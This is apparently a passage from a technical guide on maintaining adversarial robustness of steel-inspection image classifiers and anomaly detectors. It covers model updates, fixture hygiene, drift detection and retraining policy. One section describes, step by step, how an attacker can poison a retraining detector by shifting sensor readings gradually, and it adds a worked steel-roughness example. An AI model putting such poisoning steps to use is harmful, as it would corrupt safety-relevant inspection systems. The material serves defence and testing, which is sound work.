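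Across the ten updates tested, the method lowered the robustness negative flip rate by an average of only 0.18 percentage points compared with simply switching to the new model, or fewer than four images in 2,000. In the update from M3 to M5, the number of flips fell from 126 to 120. In three updates, it rose. The method worked better on unaltered images, where the average error rate fell by 1.6 points and the negative flip rate by 1.0.

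The experiment also shows that fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on selected data, can make a model less robust. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned M5 with an earlier method that reduces ordinary negative flips and uses no attacked images. M5's error on unaltered images fell from 12.9% to 6.8%, but its robust error rose from 40.7% to 66.1%, and its robustness negative flips rose from 126 to 522. A plant that fine-tunes a robust model on recent production images could lose robustness in the same way while its ordinary test results improve, so it should rerun its recomputed fixtures after every fine-tuning.

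Ghiani and colleagues used the same earlier method on their malware detectors, and it cut ordinary negative flips by up to half. Imitating an old model seems to preserve its correct answers on unaltered inputs much better than its resistance to attack.

A plant with time to run two models could instead keep the old one and accept a part only if both versions accept it. An attacker would then need one altered image that fools both. The attacks found errors in M5 on 813 images, and in both M3 and M5 on 687 of those. If every error were an escape, the combined rule would lower the measured escape rate from 41% to at most 34%. It would also reject every sound part that either version rejects.

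### Keeping some tests out of training

Once a fixture's images are used for training, it no longer measures general robustness. Suppose the steel classifier accepts 12 of 90 images with added scratches. The engineers add all 90 to the training data, and the next version accepts none of them. Running the same fixture again can't show whether the classifier has learned that bright lines don't turn patches into scratches or has memorised the 90 images.

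Training on the unaltered base images, or on other photographs of the same sheets, can also contaminate the test, because the model learns those surfaces beforehand. The plant should therefore divide its data by sheet or delivery, not by image. Reusing an attack method is less harmful. If the engineers train with PGD on some sheets and test with PGD on others, they can learn whether resistance to a known attack extends to new steel, but not whether it extends to new attacks.

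The plant can divide its attacks and images into three groups.

| Group | Steel example | Who uses it | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attacks | PGD and drawn scratches on training images | Engineers, as often as they like | Training worked on these images |
| Gate fixtures | The same attacks on held-out sheets | The harness, for each release candidate | Resistance to known attacks on new steel |
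| Sealed attack families | Slight warping of the image; uneven lighting | Someone outside the training team, perhaps twice a year | Some resistance to attacks that nobody trained for |

A sealed family should use a different kind of attack from those used in training. Changing PGD from 20 steps to 30 is not enough. If images of defective steel are scarce, the sealed attacks can use the same base images as the gate, because those images are also kept out of training.

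Past failures are an exception. The plant can train on them and still replay them as a regression test.

Engineers can overfit to the gate fixtures by using them repeatedly, even without training on them. Suppose they build 20 candidate models, each with a true robust accuracy of 60%, and test them all on the same 200 images. If the candidates' errors were independent, the best would score about 66.5% on average. If the errors overlapped as much as those of M3 and M5, it would still score about 63.4%. In both cases the best candidate would seem to be an improvement, although its true robust accuracy is the same as the others'.

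Baitieva and colleagues found a similar habit in research on industrial anomaly detection. Many papers use the test set to decide when to stop training, or report only the result from the epoch that scored best on it. Both practices can make a detector look better than it is. In their own comparison, Baitieva and colleagues fixed the number of epochs in advance.

To limit overfitting to the gate, the plant can replace the gate's base images after perhaps 20 candidates and move the old ones into the training data, where their labels are still useful. Once engineers have changed the model in response to a sealed family's results, that family belongs with the gate fixtures or training attacks, and the plant needs a new sealed family.

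### Attacks that were not in the training

Sealed families matter because training against one attack can leave a model almost defenceless against another. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 model against ℓ2 changes, then tested it with other attacks, including StAdv, which warps the image slightly. When they fine-tuned the model on each new attack in turn, it lost much of its resistance to earlier ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

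| Training | Unaltered | ℓ2 attack | Warping | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 attack only | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 |
| Then fine-tuned on warping | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 |
| Then fine-tuned on the ℓ∞ attack | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 |

Fine-tuning on the ℓ∞ attack restored the resistance to ℓ2 changes but removed most of the resistance to warping. A plant that retrains only on its latest failure could repeatedly bring back old weaknesses in the same way. For example, training on oil stains could undo an earlier fix for brush marks.

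Including old attacks in the fine-tuning helps. When Dai and colleagues trained on whichever of the two known attacks did more damage to each image, the model scored 57.1% under the ℓ2 attack and 58.7% under warping. The training took four hours instead of 2.8. Winter and colleagues similarly found that object detectors resisted attack best after training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims.

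Dai and colleagues also tried to prepare the model for attacks not used in training. They added a penalty for how far the class scores move when an attack alters the image. After training only on ℓ2 attacks, the model scored 48.2% under warping with the penalty, compared with 2.1% without it. The penalty reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 1.7 points and made training take about twice as long.

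Resistance to unseen attacks remained uneven. In a separate test with 12 types of attack, a model trained only against ℓ∞ changes scored 51.0% on that attack, 75.9% on an unfamiliar one called Glitch and 6.3% on warping. It resisted all 12 on only 1.3% of the images, and the penalty raised that share to 5.5%. The test used photographs rather than images of steel, but the results give no reason to assume that a classifier trained against 8-step pixel changes will resist brush marks.

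### Poisoning through the feedback loop

Factories also retrain on ordinary production images, for instance to keep up with drift, so anyone who can influence those images can influence the next model. NIST gives the example of detectors for cyberattacks on industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent data because a plant's normal signals change over time, and an attacker who controls a sensor can use the retraining to make a later attack look normal.

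The example comes from Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They used sensor readings, not images, from a small water-treatment testbed. The attacker eventually wants to report a false water level so that a tank overflows or runs dry. A sudden false reading would raise an alarm, and the detector retrains only on data that raised none. The attacker therefore moves the readings gradually:

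1. Try a reading halfway between the current one and the target.
2. If it would raise an alarm, try a smaller step.
3. If not, send it, wait for the detector to retrain on it, and continue from there.
4. Stop when the detector accepts the target reading.

When the detector analyzed very short stretches of data, this method worked for all seven simulated attacks, with at most 11 false sequences for each. A lower alarm threshold and longer stretches of data made poisoning harder, and one attack then failed. Kravchik and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it retrained, but a supplier would usually know much less.

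The same approach could work on an anomaly detector that retrains on the parts it has accepted. Suppose a mill supplies all of a plant's steel, and the detector rejects any sheet more than 3 units rougher than the average training sheet. That average starts at 0, and the mill wants to sell sheets with a roughness of 9. Each month it delivers steel 2.5 units rougher than the current average. If the plant retrains only on the latest month's accepted sheets, the average rises to 2.5, 5 and then 7.5. After three retrainings, the detector accepts sheets with a roughness of up to 10.5.

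Keeping a fixed reference set prevents this. If half of the training images always come from the original, trusted sheets, the average in this example cannot rise above 2.5, and the detector never accepts a roughness above 5.5. But the detector also follows legitimate changes only halfway, so the plant would have to update the reference set when it approves a new material.

Bad data can also enter by accident. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, describe how missing labels, misaligned timestamps or careless merging of files can mix attack records into the "normal" data. They added such records, equal to 1% to 10% of the clean data, to the training data of 11 detectors for the same kind of water plant. A detector's performance on clean data did not predict how much the added records would degrade it. Performance fell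 most in detectors that judge a reading by its distance from its neighbours or by how densely those neighbours are packed. PatchCore also compares new images with stored examples of good parts, so a defective part among those examples might hide similar defects, but the study did not test image detectors.

Attackers have exploited continuous updating in systems outside factories. NIST describes attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails, and a case where someone submitted variants of a ransomware program to the VirusTotal service to make it misclassify that family. NIST also notes that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. A steel mill has a little of that control whenever its customer retrains a model on steel the mill delivered.

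### Checks on images and labels

Letting the model label its own training data is the most dangerous shortcut. If the steel classifier confidently labels a patchy sheet as scratched and the image enters the training set with that label, the next version learns to repeat the mistake. An inspector should label every new training image without seeing the model's answer. Wrong labels did far more damage than altered images in the NTNU and VTT experiments on steel.

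Before each retraining, the plant can make the following checks:

- **Origin.** Each image needs a digital fingerprint made at capture and a record of its camera, time, delivery, model version and labeller.
- **Share per source.** A limit on the proportion of new images from one supplier or labeller restricts what any of them can do. If there is only one supplier, the fixed reference set has to do this job.
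- **Labels.** A second inspector relabels about 150 random images, enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label if 2% are wrong.
- **Effect on the model.** Engineers train one candidate with the new data and one without, then compare them on trusted images with McNemar's test. NIST describes a method that does this for single training examples and discards those that lower accuracy. Testing whole deliveries is cheaper.
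- **Way back.** The plant keeps a copy of each training set and model. If it later discovers poisoning, it can trace the bad images, remove them and retrain.

Label checks do not catch gradual poisoning, because each slightly rougher sheet may have the correct label when it arrives. To detect it, the plant can compare the latest training images with the original reference set, not just with the previous month's. It should also keep some old defective sheets that fell just outside the acceptance limit as a permanent test fixture. If a new model version accepts sheets that every earlier version rejected, the engineers should find out which deliveries moved the limit before releasing that version.

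## Telling drift, attack and a weaker model apart

If robust accuracy falls between two test runs, the new model may be weaker, the steel or the lighting may have changed, or the engineers may have updated the attack. Each cause needs a different response. For example, retraining is the wrong response if the lamp needs replacing. Most of the evidence on telling these causes apart comes from everyday photographs and tables of numbers. One study took place in a working steel plant, but it used pressure readings, not images.

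### Three kinds of drift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of images, p(x), while the correct label for any given image, p(y | x), stays the same. A worn lamp that darkens every photograph causes covariate shift, as long as the defects remain visible. If the light becomes so dim that patchy and scratched steel look alike, p(y | x) has changed too.

Label shift is a change in the mix of classes, p(y), while each class still looks the same. If a new steel supplier raises the share of patchy sheets from 1% to 5%, a model that misses 10% of them will miss 50 per 10,000 sheets delivered instead of 10, although it is no worse at recognising patches. The new supplier's steel will probably also have a different texture, which adds covariate shift.

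Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), the correct label for the same image. If a customer who accepted scratches up to 20 mm long lowers the limit to 10 mm, the correct label for a photograph of a 15 mm scratch changes from "accept" to "reject". The steel classifier partly avoids this because it only names defects, and a separate rule turns the names into actions. If the plant stops tolerating scratches altogether, it can change the rule without retraining the classifier.

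*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers use "data drift" and "concept drift" interchangeably, and that many supposed detectors of concept drift monitor only the inputs. A plant buying a drift detector should ask which changes it can detect.

### A drift detector step by step

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because moving a part slightly to the left changes thousands of values. A detector can instead compare embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network summarises each image. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested several detectors of this kind. One uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two samples are. It works as follows:

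1. Compute embeddings for a reference sample, taken when the model was working well, and for a recent sample.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of embeddings a and b as κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where σ is the median distance between points in the combined sample. Identical embeddings score 1 and distant ones nearly 0.
3. Calculate MMD² = (average κ between old images) + (average κ between new images) − 2 × (average κ between an old image and a new one).
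4. Mix the two samples, split them at random into groups of the original sizes and recalculate. Repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, report drift.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, with old images at 0 and 1 and new ones at 2 and 3. The median distance between points is 1.5, which gives points 1 apart a similarity of 0.51, points 2 apart 0.07 and points 3 apart 0.002. The average similarity is 0.51 within each sample and 0.16 between them, so MMD² = 0.51 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.70. No other split of the four points gives a larger value, but there are only three ways to split them into two pairs, so chance alone would produce this result a third of the time. A real test needs far more images, usually hundreds.

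In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, Rabanser and colleagues detected data shift best by comparing the outputs of a classifier already trained on the original task. A plant could therefore start by comparing its own inspection model's class scores.

The detector cannot pick up concept drift if the images stay the same. It can also miss a change that the embedding does not capture. For example, a network that has learned to ignore brightness may give similar embeddings under a new lamp and a worn one. Rabanser and colleagues think such misses are unlikely unless someone causes them deliberately, and they do not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

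Drift can set off an alarm without being harmful. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found significant changes in 190 of 428 features in a payment-fraud dataset, but no consistent loss of performance. To check for harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. A person then labels the images that this classifier identifies as new with the highest confidence, and the engineers check whether the original model gets them right.

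### Why a drift detector can miss an attack

MMD compares whole samples, so it cannot show whether an individual image is suspicious. It is also much less sensitive when an attack affects few images. If an attacker alters a share *q* of the images, the average embedding moves only *q* times as far as it would if they altered every image. MMD² is the square of that distance, so it is only *q*² times as large.

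Suppose 200 images are enough to detect an attack that alters all of them. If the same attack alters only 10% of images, MMD² falls to a hundredth of its value. Sampling noise in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images, so detection would then take about 20,000 images. If the attacker altered one image in 1,000, it would take about 200 million. This detector is therefore very unlikely to catch a supplier who disguises a few bad sheets, and the plant also needs checks on individual parts, such as a second photograph from another camera.

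An attack that alters every image could look like ordinary drift. A permanent reference piece helps narrow down the cause. If the plant photographs the same steel plate at the start of every shift and the plate's image changes, something has happened to the lamp, lens, camera or network link. If the plate looks the same but the production images have drifted, the production steel has probably changed. Neither result shows whether anyone made the change on purpose, and drift detectors can miss deliberate, gradual change.

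### Diagnosing a seven-point fall

Suppose robust accuracy was 62% in the January run and 55% in the April run. Between the runs, the plant released a new model, collected new base images and updated its attack code. To find what caused the drop, engineers run the January attack, with all its original settings, on both models with both sets of base images. They then compare the results with the April run, which used the new attack. The numbers below are invented.

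| Cause | Old model, old images | New model, old images | Old model, new images | New model, new images | New model, new images, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 62% | 55% | 62% | 55% | 55% |
| Changed images | 62% | 62% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| New attack | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 55% |
| New model weak only on new images | 62% | 62% | 62% | 55% | 55% |
| A bit of everything | 62% | 59% | 60% | 57% | 55% |

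The fourth pattern could occur if the engineers trained the new model mostly on the previous supplier's steel. In the last row, the model accounts for 3 points, the images for 2 and the attack for 2.

If only the new attack lowers the score, the engineers should also run it on the old model to see whether the attack has improved or the new model has a weakness that the January attack missed. Running the six combinations the plant has not yet tried would cost about €150 in computing, even with the thorough 8.3-hour test.

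Small differences in the table may be noise. With 2,000 base images in each set, the 95% margin of error on a difference between old and new images is about ±3 points, so the 2-point image effect in the last row could be due to chance. With only 200 images in each set, the margin would be nearly ±10 points, and the whole fall from 62% to 55% could be due to chance.

If the images seem to be the cause, engineers should look at accuracy without an attack. Suppose it fell from 97% in January to 90% in April, while accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 55%. Of the images it classified correctly without an attack, the model resisted the attack on 64% in January (62/97) and 61% in April (55/90). Most of the fall in accuracy under attack therefore comes from mistakes the model makes even without an attack.

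A change in the mix of classes can also account for the whole fall in robust accuracy. If robust accuracy is 70% on patches and 40% on crazing, a set with 27% crazing scores 62% and a set with 50% crazing scores 55%, even though the model is equally robust in both cases. Comparing the scores class by class shows when this has happened. If the acceptance standard has changed, an inspector also has to relabel the old images before anyone can compare them with the new ones.

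The harness tests the model only against its own attacks, so a lower score doesn't mean that someone is attacking the line. Real tampering could still affect the score if altered parts got into the new base images, where it would look like drift in the images. Engineers can check for this by splitting the new images by supplier, camera and date. If the score falls only for one mill's steel and the reference plate shows no change, they have reason to examine that mill's sheets.

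### Robustness under natural shift

Changes in imaging conditions can greatly reduce adversarial robustness, at least for everyday photographs. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 706 models on photographs altered by noise, blur, fog and other changes, and on photographs from other sources. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks and 27 points for models trained on ImageNet.

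In the CIFAR-10 tests with ℓ∞ attacks, changes in contrast lowered accuracy under attack by 32 points and fog lowered it by 30. These are probably the closest equivalents to a failing lamp or a dirty lens. Across all the shifts, the most robust of the leading models fell from 70.7% to 44.4% under attack, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0%. An average can also be misleading, because one model lost 46 points under a type of noise that reduced the others' accuracy by about 9.

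Models that were more robust on the original photographs usually remained more robust after a shift, but this relation was weaker for noise, fog and contrast. On ImageNet, models with 10 points more robust accuracy on the original photographs had only about one point more on the foggy ones.

A drift detector's reading may be a poor measure of how much robustness a model has lost. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained models on several kinds of image and tested them on another. On one data set, which mixes photographs with drawings and paintings, robust accuracy fell from 76.0% to 56.7%. On photographs of wild animals from cameras at different sites, it fell from 52.9% to 4.0%, even though the attack could change each pixel by only 2 grey steps. Visual similarity between the training and test images did not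 predict the drop well.

There seems to be no published experiment that attacks an industrial inspection model before and after a natural shift, so the evidence covers only performance without an attack. Baitieva and colleagues added noise, blur, shadows and changes of colour and perspective to images from three inspection data sets. PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and RD4AD's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, about as good as guessing. Real changes of lighting, background and camera angle in photographs of aircraft-engine blades did less damage to some detectors. MMR's score fell only from 84.8% to 81.8%, while GLASS's fell from 72.7% to 55.6%.

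### Do robustness scores give early warning of drift?

In theory, robustness tests could reveal drift before ordinary accuracy falls, because drift may move images closer to the model's decision boundary before it pushes any of them across. In the earlier example, the changes needed to fool model A on ten images were 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 grey steps, so its robust accuracy at 8 steps was 60%. If a fading lamp reduces each of these distances to the boundary by 2 steps, robust accuracy falls to 20% while ordinary accuracy stays at 100%. If it reduces them by 4 steps, the model gets two of the ten images wrong without any attack.

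This works only if the harness uses recent base images. If the images are old and the model is unchanged, drift cannot affect the score. Recent images need labels, and once the plant has those, it can also measure ordinary accuracy directly. Robust accuracy would then be worth measuring to detect drift only if it fell noticeably earlier than ordinary accuracy.

Drift may also cause failures suddenly. *CNS-Bench* (2025) gradually increased the strength of various changes to photographs. Classifiers failed on more and more images as the snow increased, but with a change towards a cartoon style, most failures began at about the same strength. If drift made many images fail at about the same point, there would be less time for a warning.

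Comparisons between models give little support to the idea of an early warning. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's robust accuracy on the original photographs and its ordinary accuracy after a shift. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and found that, for the same network design, greater resistance to attack came with less resistance to natural changes. According to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), training methods that help against artificial image changes bring little or no consistent benefit on real shifts. But none of these studies measured how one model's score changes over time, which is what an early warning depends on.

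Ahmed comes closer by putting drift tests and robustness tests in the same suite, but the case study did not examine whether robustness fell first, so the claim lacks direct evidence. A plant could run its own trial by dimming a lamp in 5% steps, photographing the same 200 labelled sheets at each step, and recording which of robust accuracy, MMD and ordinary accuracy reaches its alarm limit first.

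### Refreshing the base images

Drift makes fixtures stale. If the base images show last year's steel under last year's lamp, the score may stay at 62% while robust accuracy on today's steel drops to 50%. Replacing every image before each run would keep the test relevant, but the plant could no longer tell a change in the model from a change in the images. Two sets solve this problem:

- **Anchor set:** 1,000 images that never change and that nobody uses for training or for release decisions. It shows the trend.
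- **Rotating set:** 1,000 images, of which the plant replaces the oldest 250 every three months. It shows how the model copes with current production, and the release gate uses it. After harmful drift, the plant replaces the whole set at once.

The plant should report the two scores separately, each with a margin of about ±3 points. Both sets need fixed class proportions so that a change in the mix of defects doesn't change the score. The new images should come from a random sample of production, with extra sampling for rare defects, and an inspector should label them. If the plant collected only parts that the model had rejected, the test would never include the defects the model misses. Whenever engineers replace images, they should run the current model on both the outgoing and the incoming ones to see how much of the next change in the score comes from the replacement.

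If the anchor score holds steady and the rotating score falls, the images have probably changed. If both fall, the engineers should suspect the model or the attack code. If only the anchor score falls, the new model may have adapted to current steel and become worse on older steel, which matters only if the old conditions could return. When the product changes so much that the anchor images no longer represent it, the plant can start a new anchor set and run it alongside the old one for at least one release.

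Labelling images is the main work in this scheme, but a result from Li and colleagues suggests that a plant could estimate robust accuracy on new images without labelling them all. They found a nearly linear relationship between how often two robust models agree on attacked versions of the original photographs and how often they agree on attacked versions of the shifted ones. Nobody seems to have tried this method on a production line.

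### Deciding when to retrain

Published pipelines use quite different triggers for retraining. The pipeline in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna, 2025) retrains when a weighted sum of six measures exceeds a threshold. Four of the measures, including MMD, compare old and new data. The other two are the changes in accuracy and in the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found. The sum ignores the direction of these two changes, so an improvement in accuracy also raises the total.

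One study simulated drift in seven data sets, including the inspection images of MVTec AD and VisA. Average accuracy was 69% without retraining and 75% with either the study's retraining trigger or a fixed schedule. The trigger led to an average of 1.4 retrainings, compared with three for the schedule, and cost a third less. It also cost 17% less than retraining whenever a detector reported drift. These figures are averages over all seven data sets, most of which contain no images, so they are a poor guide to savings on an inspection line.

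CDSeer, a 2024 method by Pham and colleagues, looks for concept drift without labelling all the data. It groups recent data into clusters, and an expert labels one example from each. It then trains a second model on these labels and raises an alarm when that model disagrees with the main model unusually often. On router data from the telecoms company Ericsson, CDSeer needed labels for 0.6% of the data, compared with 48.1% for an earlier method. Both found all the known drifts, but 71.4% of CDSeer's alarms were correct, compared with 14.3% of the earlier method's. The only image test used tiny pictures of clothes with artificially switched labels.

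The evidence from a working plant comes from Uddeholm, a Swedish steelmaker. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin, 2025) describes a model that predicts how far a vacuum pump will lower the pressure in a furnace. A detector triggers updates to the model by comparing each new change in the data with the usual range of past changes, instead of using a fixed limit. The best version updated this way had an average error below 0.51, compared with just under 0.58 for the best version updated at regular intervals. More frequent updates helped with both methods, so the number of updates may explain part of the difference.

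In Dasari's 3,933 simulated runs, models that stayed fixed between retrainings did better with scheduled retraining than with triggers when drift was sudden or gradual. The advantage was about 9 to 16 points of accuracy on synthetic data and up to 27 points on network traffic. Triggers based on the error rate used up most of their permitted retrainings on noise before the drift began, and the statistical detector ADWIN missed gradual drift. Triggers did better only when conditions alternated. The simulations used simple linear models and supplied correct labels immediately, which few factories can do. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that when labels arrive late, a cautious policy that learns when to retrain can beat a schedule with the same number of retrainings.

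*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes retraining when the probability of a real shift is greater than the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of leaving an outdated model in place. If those costs are €4,000 and €20,000, the plant should retrain once it thinks a real shift is more than 20% likely. Retraining isn't always the right remedy, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) also considers raising an alert or returning to an earlier model.

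Because the evidence is mixed, a fixed schedule is a reasonable default for an inspection model. None of these pipelines uses robust accuracy as a trigger, but a plant can add it by treating a confirmed fall in robust accuracy on the rotating set like a drift alarm. The plant should diagnose the cause of an alarm before retraining the model.

| Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|
| Worn lamp or dirty lens | Replace or clean it, then photograph the reference plate again |
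| New material | Label new images and refresh the rotating set; retrain if either accuracy or robust accuracy has fallen |
| New acceptance standard | Relabel the base images; change the decision rule or retrain |
| Weaker model | Return to the previous version if it handles current images and attacks better |
| Better attack code | Rescore the old model; retrain if the weakness matters in practice |
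| Suspected tampering | Keep the parts and images, and leave them out of the training data |
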